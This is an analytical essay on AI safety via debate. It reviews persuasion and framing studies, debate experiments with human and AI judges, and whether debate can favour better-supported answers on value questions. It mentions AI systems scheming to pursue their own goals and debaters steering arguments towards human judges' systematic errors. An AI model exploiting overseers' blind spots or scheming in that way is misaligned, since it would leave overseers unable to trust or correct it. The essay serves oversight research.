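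Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is also harder to identify on value questions. Someone who knows why the flag moved in the Moon landing footage can see what a misleading account left out. In an argument about the minimum wage, though, one advocate may dwell on families who can't pay their rent and another on small firms that might close. Both may be telling the truth, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about which advocate left out what mattered most.

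## What changes when people hear both sides?

When one person hears both of those minimum-wage advocates, each advocate supplies what the other left out and can answer the other's claims. Nearly all the experiments described so far used one-sided exposure, in which a person hears the case for only one side. A debate is two-sided exposure, and the effect of each case alone may not predict the effect of hearing both.

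### Adding the effects or comparing the cases

The simplest prediction is that the effects of the two sides add up. Suppose that a control group averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, people who hear only the case for a policy average 58, and people who hear only the case against it average 42. Persuasion is direction-neutral here because each case moves people eight points. If the effects add up, people who hear both cases will average 50 + 8 − 8 = 50, the same as the control group.

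People might instead compare the cases, so that a good rebuttal removes part of a case's effect. Suppose that six of the eight points in favour come from claims that an opponent can't discredit, but only two of the eight points against do. Each case still moves people eight points when they hear it alone, because nobody rebuts it. But people who hear both will average 50 + 6 − 2, or 54.

The one-sided results are identical in both scenarios, so no experiment that shows people one side at a time can tell them apart. It takes a fourth group that hears both sides. If B is that group's average, and C, F and A are the averages for the control group, the case for and the case against, then adding up predicts

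B = F + A − C

Any departure from this means that hearing one case changed the effect of the other. Departures are hard to detect because they combine the errors in four averages. If each one-sided effect has a standard error of 1.5 points and the groups are the same size, the standard error of the departure is about 2.1 points, so the four-point departure in this example would fall just short of statistical significance.

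A departure also doesn't prove that the better-supported side gained. A claim may survive because it is true, or because the opponent ran out of time or didn't know how to answer it. A skilled debater can discredit a true claim.

### Competing messages in political science

Political scientists were studying two-sided exposure long before chatbots could argue. Much of their work concerns framing, which means presenting an issue in terms of one consideration, such as describing welfare spending as a chance for poor people to get ahead. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that framing experiments usually gave people one frame at a time, while in real politics each side attacks the other's frame. In their survey experiments, people heard a frame for one side, a frame for the other, or both. One experiment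 set helping poor people get ahead against higher taxes. The other, about whether to allow a rally by an extremist group, set free speech against public safety.

Each frame, when heard alone, moved opinion in its direction. People who heard both were more likely to take the side that matched principles they already held.

This complicates the two predictions. Suppose half the audience cares most about free speech and moves six points towards allowing the rally, while the other half cares most about safety and moves six points against it. The average stays the same, as it would if the two cases had cancelled out, even though everyone has moved. An experimenter who looks only at averages would miss this, so a two-sided experiment on a value question needs to record beforehand which principles people care about most.

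Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, varied the strength of the frames as well. Their main experiment concerned a proposal to limit urban growth. The arguments in favour were protecting open space (strong) and building a sense of community (weak). The arguments against were the cost to the economy (strong) and doubts about voters' competence to decide the matter (weak). Participants saw different combinations of these arguments, sometimes with one repeated.

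Strong arguments beat weak ones, even when the weak ones were repeated, and two strong opposing arguments roughly cancelled out. Most of this would also happen if people simply added up the effects of the arguments they heard, since a weak argument has little effect to add. Better evidence that people compare arguments is that a weak argument sometimes backfired when it appeared beside a strong opposing one, pushing people further towards the opposing side.

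Chong and Druckman had other people rate the strength of the arguments in advance, which avoids the circularity of calling an argument strong because it won. But these ratings measure how persuasive an argument seems, not how well the evidence supports it. In a review published the same year, they warned readers not to mistake strong frames for intellectually or morally superior ones, because a strong frame can rest on exaggeration or lies. Their results therefore suggest that competition favours arguments people find compelling, but leave open whether those arguments are better supported. Neither team had the two sides reply to each other, so the experiments provide little evidence about rebuttal.

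### Debates on questions with known answers

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a long text that the judge could not read. Human judges were right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for people who had neither the text nor a debate. Accuracy also rose when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. If the two cases had been equally persuasive and their effects had simply added up, making both debaters more persuasive would not have changed accuracy. But the debaters could back their claims with quotations that the judge knew to be genuine, which greatly helps the side that the text supports.

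Later results have been less uniform. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and a wider range of tasks. The judges always did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for a randomly chosen answer. But they did consistently better with a debate than on their own only when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, turned to a more politically disputed subject, COVID-19. They used 121 claims that researchers had already checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. They first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then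 argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random.

Judges were right 63.2 per cent of the time before a debate and 70.1 per cent after it. With consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser, their accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The ten-point difference between the final figures overstates the benefit of debate, because half the advisers argued for the wrong answer, so someone who always followed the adviser would be right only half the time. The seven-point rise after debate is a better measure of how much the true side gained.

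Consultancy is also a test of one-sided persuasion in both directions. Rahman and colleagues break its results down by whether the adviser was right and whether the judge already agreed. Combining those groups gives the overall effect of each direction:

| | Judges right before | Judges right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 61.9% | 83.9% | +22.0 points |
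| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 60.9% | 37.4% | −23.5 points |
| Debate between the two | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 points |

One-sided arguments moved judges by almost the same number of percentage points whether they supported the true side or the false one, but the true side gained when judges heard both. If the two effects had simply added up, accuracy would have fallen by 1.5 points. This looks like the second scenario above, in which two cases are equally persuasive alone but one holds up better under attack.

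The evidence is much weaker on the odds scale, however. The adviser with the right answer multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 3.2, and the adviser with the wrong answer divided them by about 2.6. Applying both effects to the debate group's starting odds predicts about 68 per cent accuracy, which is two points below the actual figure, a gap that chance could easily explain. Most of the true side's gain in debate could therefore have come from an advantage it already had in one-sided persuasion that doesn't show up in the percentages.

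An adviser with the right answer persuaded 75 per cent of the judges who disagreed, while an adviser with the wrong answer persuaded only 51 per cent. The totals still came out level because about three fifths of judges began with the right answer, which gave the wrong side more people to convert. Part of the gap in persuasion rates may reflect less settled opinions among judges who started out wrong. Even when the adviser agreed with them, 19 per cent of these judges changed their answer, compared with 10 per cent of judges who started out right.

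The transcripts give some direct evidence that the debaters answered each other. Two language models checked them for persuasion techniques, and both detected the speaker using conflicting evidence in 67 per cent of debates, compared with 43 to 56 per cent of consultancies. They detected debaters pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies in 7 or 8 per cent of debates, and advisers doing so in at most 3 per cent of consultancies. Rahman and colleagues didn't test whether those replies changed judges' minds, which they could have done by adding a third condition in which judges read the two cases side by side with no replies.

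Debate helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancies. Debate was less good at correcting confident mistakes. When judges were at least 70 per cent confident in a wrong answer, it corrected them only a third of the time. Judges also remained overconfident. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, and someone who always claimed to be 50 per cent confident would score 0.25.

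Debate's advantage over consultancy in judges' accuracy was 15.2 points for those with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the latter was not statistically significant. Accuracy rose by about seven points after a debate in both groups, so the difference comes from consultancy. Among judges who had been right, a single adviser arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 61 per cent of those with mainstream views and only 39 per cent of sceptics. Perhaps people who are used to distrusting official accounts of the pandemic also distrust a chatbot that contradicts them.

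It is less clear whether AI judges respond to debate as people do. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the background and beliefs of their human judges, GPT-4o judged correctly 78.5 per cent of the time after debates tailored to those beliefs, more often than the people themselves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the opposite for weaker models. Its prompts instruct AI judges with an assigned belief to take their earlier answer into account and ignore knowledge from outside the debate, but allow them to change their minds if the reasons are strong enough. A model may stick to its first answer partly because it takes these instructions more literally than a person would.

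AI judges may not be persuaded by the same arguments as people, even when they are equally accurate. In the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o without an assigned background was right 70 per cent of the time, about as often as the human judges, but it gave the same verdict as they did only 68 per cent of the time. Two judges who were each right 70 per cent of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree 58 per cent of the time.

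In all these experiments, a debate succeeds when the judge ends up with the accepted answer. The question of whether eating meat is wrong has no accepted answer, so the same seven-point shift in a debate about it wouldn't show that the better case had won. One debater might have been better at replying. The COVID-19 results do give some reason to think an opponent helps people judge the factual claims within such a debate.

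### When the listener argues back

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate policy and moral questions. They randomly assigned each participant a proposition, a side to argue and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. The two sides took turns to open, rebut and conclude over about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before they knew which side they would argue, and again after the debate. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

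The 30 propositions ranged from whether to keep the penny to whether colleges should consider race in admissions. According to an earlier working paper on the experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers left out questions that people couldn't discuss without looking up data, such as whether humans are the main cause of climate change. This makes the experiment more relevant to value questions than the COVID-19 debates are, but it also leaves debaters with fewer factual claims to check in a rebuttal.

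When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people without it (95 per cent interval 26 to 161). Without the information, GPT-4 did not differ detectably from a human opponent. The article originally reported that GPT-4 was also more persuasive with the information than without it, but an *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim after the researchers found a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, so the experiment doesn't establish that the personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

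Salvi and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4 persuaded better for one side than the other. They reversed the ratings of people who had argued in favour, so that a higher number always meant agreement with the opponent, and then analysed both sides together. They have published the debates, so someone could analyse each side separately. But only 300 people debated GPT-4, or ten per proposition, with about five on each side. Pooling the propositions would provide more people but a less useful answer, because "in favour" means something different for each proposition, such as keeping the penny or supporting race-conscious admissions.

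In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to finish closer to the side they had been assigned to argue. People who have to make a case may persuade themselves of it, or at least become reluctant to abandon it. Participants in this kind of debate have a stake in one side, unlike a judge who listens to two other speakers.

In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some participants argued for their own opinion while an AI opposed it, and others argued against their own opinion while an AI defended it. Those who argued for their own opinion moved further towards the other side. Compared with people who wrote an essay without an AI, they showed a reduction in opinion polarisation of 0.43 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that arguing against your own view usually encourages you to reconsider it, but not when a fluent and apparently knowledgeable chatbot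 is defending that view. If so, the AI's arguments influenced participants more than their own arguments did, even though everyone was exposed to both sides. The change did not extend to three other issues.

### Two AI advocates and one listener

A short search found no experiment that measured how people's opinions changed after they heard two AI advocates argue opposite sides of a policy or moral question. Carro and colleagues had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas, but the judge was another model, which usually favoured whichever debater spoke second. The corrections in the conspiracy-theory experiments exposed people to both sides, but always in the same order and with a warning attached to the first side.

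The nearest substitute is *This House Debates AI*, which put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn debates, in the formal style of a university debating society. Five raters who didn't know which speaker was the AI scored each debate and gave their own position before and after. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. It scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

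Raters tended to move towards the side they had declared the winner, whether a person or the model had argued it. The better argument may have persuaded them, but they chose the winner themselves, and someone who was coming to favour a position would probably also think that its advocate had debated well. To separate these explanations, one group would have to judge the arguments and another would have to listen to the debate and report their opinions, much as Chong and Druckman did with their frames.

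## Does equal persuasion mean that debate cannot favour the better-supported side?

No experiment has put two AI advocates in front of people on a value question, so predictions about how such a debate would go have to rest on other evidence. Pessimists start from the premise that models persuade equally well for either side, and conclude that the better-supported side has no built-in advantage. Each step of this argument has a gap, but the optimists' argument has gaps too.

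### The original argument for debate

Irving and colleagues' hope for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said that only evidence could show whether it holds in a particular setting. Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller could never have compared every destination, but can follow each reply. A debater who expects a claim to be refuted also has a reason not to make it. So if both debaters are good, the one short exchange they have is evidence about all the exchanges they could have had.

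Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from the theory of computation. Imagine that the judge is a fast program, H, which answers yes or no to a question q after seeing a statement x from Alice and a reply y from Bob. Alice wins this two-step debate if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

Each extra step lets the same simple judge settle harder questions. With enough steps, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE, which is roughly what a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. But the proof assumes the judge gets the last step right. In the holiday example, that step might be checking how long it takes to get a passport, while for a moral question it might be the judge's feeling about what matters more.

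They also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge, a third program, saw only the six pixels that the debaters revealed. When shown six random pixels instead, it identified the digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of games if the liar had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent if the liar could change its answer. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, and moral debates have no obvious equivalent of that constraint.

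A debater with the weaker side of a moral question may not be lying. As Carro and colleagues point out, lying requires believing that the claim is false, and a debater sincerely convinced of a wrong position could argue for it as effectively as its opponent. Even if lies are hard to defend, that is little reason to expect a sincere defence of eating meat to lose, whether or not eating meat is wrong.

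In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell put more weight on the judge. They describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who is willing to drop a bias will reward debaters for pointing it out, while one who enjoys hearing it confirmed will reward them for confirming it. Debate might then work for judges above some threshold of ability and make matters worse below it. They call the threshold only an intuition and don't know whether people are above it. It could also vary by question.

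Some later theorists assume that a right answer exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the usual starting point as a function that encodes our true preferences, which is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) cites subjective and fuzzily defined tasks as a reason people have to check AI output. Neither starting point establishes whether a given moral question has a better side. When Carro and colleagues ran debates on such questions, they measured who won instead of measuring accuracy.

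### Which two sides are equal?

The pessimist's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model persuades people equally well for either side of a value question.
2. When people hear both sides, the two cases remain evenly matched.
3. Judges pick the side that moved them further.
4. Therefore, the better-supported side has no built-in advantage in a debate.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. The effects were close to equal for the candidates in Canada and Poland, but unequal on feminism and on the two policies that Chen and colleagues tested. Even perfect equality would not be enough for the pessimist's argument, which needs a comparison between the better-supported side and the other one, because experimenters compare the case for a proposal with the case against it, or the left with the right.

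An experiment might cover ten issues on which we somehow know which side is better supported. On each issue, the better-supported case moves people eight points and the other case moves them four. If "for" is better supported on five issues and "against" on the other five, the cases for and against both average (5 × 8 + 5 × 4) / 10 = 6 points. The experiment would therefore find equal average persuasion in both directions, even though the better-supported side moved people twice as far on every issue.

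Persuasion can also be unequal without favouring the better-supported side. Suppose that on all ten issues the case in favour moves people eight points and the case against moves them four, whichever side is better supported. The experimenter would then find a four-point gap between the two directions.

| Average effect | Better-supported side always stronger | "For" always stronger |
|---|---|---|
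| Case for | 6 | 8 |
| Case against | 6 | 4 |
| Better-supported case | 8 | 6 |
| Other case | 4 | 6 |

A gap between for and against, or between left and right, is therefore not evidence that the better-supported side persuades more. The advantage that Frantzi and colleagues found for the pro-feminist case might reflect either better arguments or GPT-4o's own leaning. Which side counts as "for" also depends on wording, since anyone who is for keeping the penny is against abolishing it. If the experimenter had worded the ten proposals so that "for" was better supported on seven of them, the pattern in the first column would have produced averages of 6.8 and 5.2, and the gap would have come entirely from the wording.

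Let d be the effect of arguing for a proposal minus the effect of arguing against it, and let s be +1 if "for" is better supported and −1 if "against" is. Experiments that compare the two directions estimate the average of d over issues. The pessimist's argument depends on the average of s × d, which nobody can calculate without first deciding which side of each issue is better supported.

The pessimist doesn't have to decide which side is better supported if the two effects are equal on every issue, because every d is then zero, and so is every s × d. The better-supported case, whichever it was, would have no advantage when people heard it alone. But none of the experiments described so far established equality issue by issue.

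### From one advocate to two

Even if models arguing alone persuaded equally well for either side of every issue, they might not do so in a debate. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the true side gained from debate, although single advisers had moved judges about as many percentage points towards either answer. Debate may also favour the better-supported side on value questions, although debaters there have fewer false claims to expose.

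Researchers assign the sides in a persuasion experiment, but in the AI debate proposed by Irving and colleagues, each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. Training can therefore amplify a small advantage. Suppose the better-supported answer wins 55 per cent of debates against its rival. An experiment with a hundred debates could easily miss the difference, but a model trained for long enough to win would still learn to give that answer nearly every time. If the worse answer won 55 per cent, the model would learn to give that one just as reliably.

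The chatbots in the persuasion experiments had no such training. Irving and Askell warn that in an experiment with unpractised debaters, the honest side could win simply because nobody has learned to lie well. Equal persuasion by untrained debaters could also be misleading, since practice might help one side much more than the other.

### What the judge decides

The third premise is wrong as it stands, because a verdict depends on where judges end up, not only on how far they move. For example, a judge might start at 70 on a scale of support from 0 to 100. If the case against moves them down 15 points and the case for moves them up five, they finish at 60, still in favour even though the case against was three times as persuasive.

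A judge's starting view can therefore decide many debates. The model that judged debates for Carro and colleagues usually chose the same side of a question whichever model argued for it, and did so 78 per cent of the time even when it heard from only one model. If judges' starting views tend to be right, the better-supported side will win most debates, though the debates may contribute nothing to that result.

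Judges can also follow rules that separate winning from persuading. In the original proposal, by Irving and colleagues, a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) relaxed this rule in its experiments. Irving and colleagues also wanted a debater to be able to win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. When people hear only one side, a weak argument may add a little to the total effect, but under this second rule it can lose the debate. Irving and colleagues admit that judges may find the rule unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge may still believe the other.

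These rules help the better-supported side only if its opponent relies more on lies or flawed arguments. Judges' verdicts may also differ from how far their own views shifted, for reasons unrelated to merit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on whether anchoring, jargon, overlooked fallacies and length bias verdicts towards one debater.

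Equal persuasion therefore doesn't imply that debate cannot favour the better-supported side. But nobody has shown that debate does favour that side on value questions, and to show it, someone would first have to define "better-supported".

### What could "better-supported" mean?

One substitute for an answer key is agreement among informed people. Irving and Askell suggest debates between experts on questions to which their field has an agreed answer, which they call "only approximate truth". An experimenter could ask people who have studied the minimum wage for years, and count a side as better supported if four fifths of them favour it. But informed people can all make the same mistake. For a long time, most educated people saw nothing wrong with denying women the vote, and by this standard a debate that persuaded someone otherwise would have failed. What people agree on may also depend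 on their community. Irving and Askell give the example of a game in which one player entrusts money to another, and the right amount to hand back may differ between cultures.

Irving and Askell describe a standard based on long reflection, which doesn't depend on what people believe now. The right answer is the one a person would give if they had overcome their biases, had all the knowledge in the world and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody can observe it, though an experimenter could approximate it by giving some judges a week and others ten minutes. People might still disagree at the end, and Irving and Askell doubt whether the idea is well defined for actual humans. One person might reach different answers depending on which argument they heard first. If people reflect by weighing arguments, a persuasive bad argument might mislead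 them for a week as well as for ten minutes, so this standard may not be independent of persuasion.

A more modest standard is whether a verdict fits the judge's other commitments. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with otherwise identical résumés, and employers responded differently depending on whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. We may not know whether an employer should call a particular applicant, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. If a debate made the name matter less to judges, it would improve their decisions by a standard they already accept. Consistency is less helpful when commitments conflict, because someone who thinks it is wrong to hurt dogs but fine to eat pigs can become consistent by giving up either view. It also doesn't help if a judge is so thoroughly prejudiced that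 their views are already consistent.

Factual accuracy is the easiest standard to apply, but also the narrowest. A case that fails without its false claims was poorly supported, at least as its advocate presented it. But a debater could get a perfect score for accuracy by appealing to principle and making hardly any factual claims. An opponent who cites twenty studies and gets one wrong would score lower, but might still have the better case.

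Some value questions may have no better side. If so, two people who agree on every fact and have thought carefully can disagree about how many lost jobs a pay rise is worth without either being wrong, and an even split among judges would be a good outcome. The debate proposal partly allows for this, because a debater may argue that a question can't be settled. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that she couldn't answer in this way.

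Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system facing such a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. In politics, however, doing nothing often favours one side. Leaving the minimum wage alone, for example, gives opponents of a rise what they wanted. We can't use equal persuasion to identify the questions that have no better side, because we would see the same result if one side were better and people couldn't tell.

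### Is it enough to beat an unaided judge?

Defenders of debate can reply that the better-supported side only has to win more often than it would if judges decided alone.

Equally persuasive debaters could fail even this test. Suppose that 70 per cent of judges start on the better-supported side, and that debate makes a third of the judges on each side switch. The better-supported side keeps two thirds of its 70 per cent and gains a third of the other 30, which leaves it with about 57 per cent. If only 41 per cent had started on that side, the same rate of switching would have raised its share to about 47 per cent. Equal switching pulls the result towards an even split, so it makes judges less accurate overall when most start out right and more accurate when most start out wrong.

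The most direct recent test is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which people judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate (p = 0.028), but changed little with a single adviser, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

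Judges were clearly more accurate here after debate than they had been unaided, but they had started below 50 per cent, so some of the gain could have come from equal switching. The percentages imply about 92 judges, which gives the final figure a 95 per cent interval of roughly 48 to 68. It therefore isn't certain that judges finished above chance. The COVID-19 debates are better evidence that debate can favour the better-supported side, because those judges started out mostly right and still improved, whereas equal switching would have lowered their accuracy.

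AI judges that already did well had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after the science debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to about 79 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

Some of debate's apparent success over unaided judges may not last. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods of supervision seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. People may keep more of this advantage on value questions, because they know their own priorities better than a model does.

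Several judges can also do better than one. In the science debates, a weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. But when panels of similar judges deliberated, a minority with the right answer changed it more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. The researchers suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in these conditions, though more diverse panels reversed the pattern. On a value question, a vote would show which values are most common among the judges, not which side is better supported.

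Testing whether a judge does better with debate than without it on a value question still requires a standard for the better verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest a partial solution. Experimenters could choose a subject on which people answering alone show a known bias, and measure whether the bias shrinks as the debate grows from one step to two or three. A reduction could show that debate improves moral judgments in one respect, without anyone having to decide which side is right.

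### Splitting a value question into parts

Defenders can also reply that a value question usually includes factual ones, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, and debate has sometimes helped people judge factual claims.

Debate already splits questions into parts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a version in which the debaters repeatedly narrow their dispute to one part of the problem, and human judges decide only the final part. If two debaters disagree about job losses, for example, the judge may only have to decide whether a particular study counted part-time workers.

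Splitting the question into narrower ones helps when the disagreement is about facts. When the debaters agree on the facts, it leaves the judge with only the value question, such as whether 10,000 lost jobs are too many for a given rise in pay. If the two sides are equally persuasive on that question, the judge has the same problem as before.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI safety research. One part of a large research question might be how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, and experts may disagree about that too. Splitting the question is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but the paper treats the extent to which they are as an open question. For value questions, it probably varies. People might weigh jobs against pay more calmly than they would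 judge a policy their party has fought over for years, but leaving out the context could also remove things they were right to consider.

The judge's answers also have to be combined. Irving and colleagues note that debate handles this perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but perhaps not otherwise. Someone who believes that employers have no right to pay less than a living wage won't treat job losses as a number to subtract from the benefits. Irving and Askell also warn that facts and values can't always be separated cleanly. For example, whether a worker whose hours are halved has "lost a job" depends partly on why we care about jobs.

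Debaters might also steer the argument towards the parts that people judge badly. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to guard against this. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction of the total. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives whichever answers Bob replaces.

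The weak point is deciding which questions to count. People might be right about 99 of every 100 questions they meet in ordinary life, while trained debaters spend most of their time on the hundredth. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could check ε when many questions have no known answer. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers. If that didn't work, researchers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". On a value question, more expertise and time are a practical version of long reflection, so they would help only if longer reflection tends to produce better answers and not just more settled ones.
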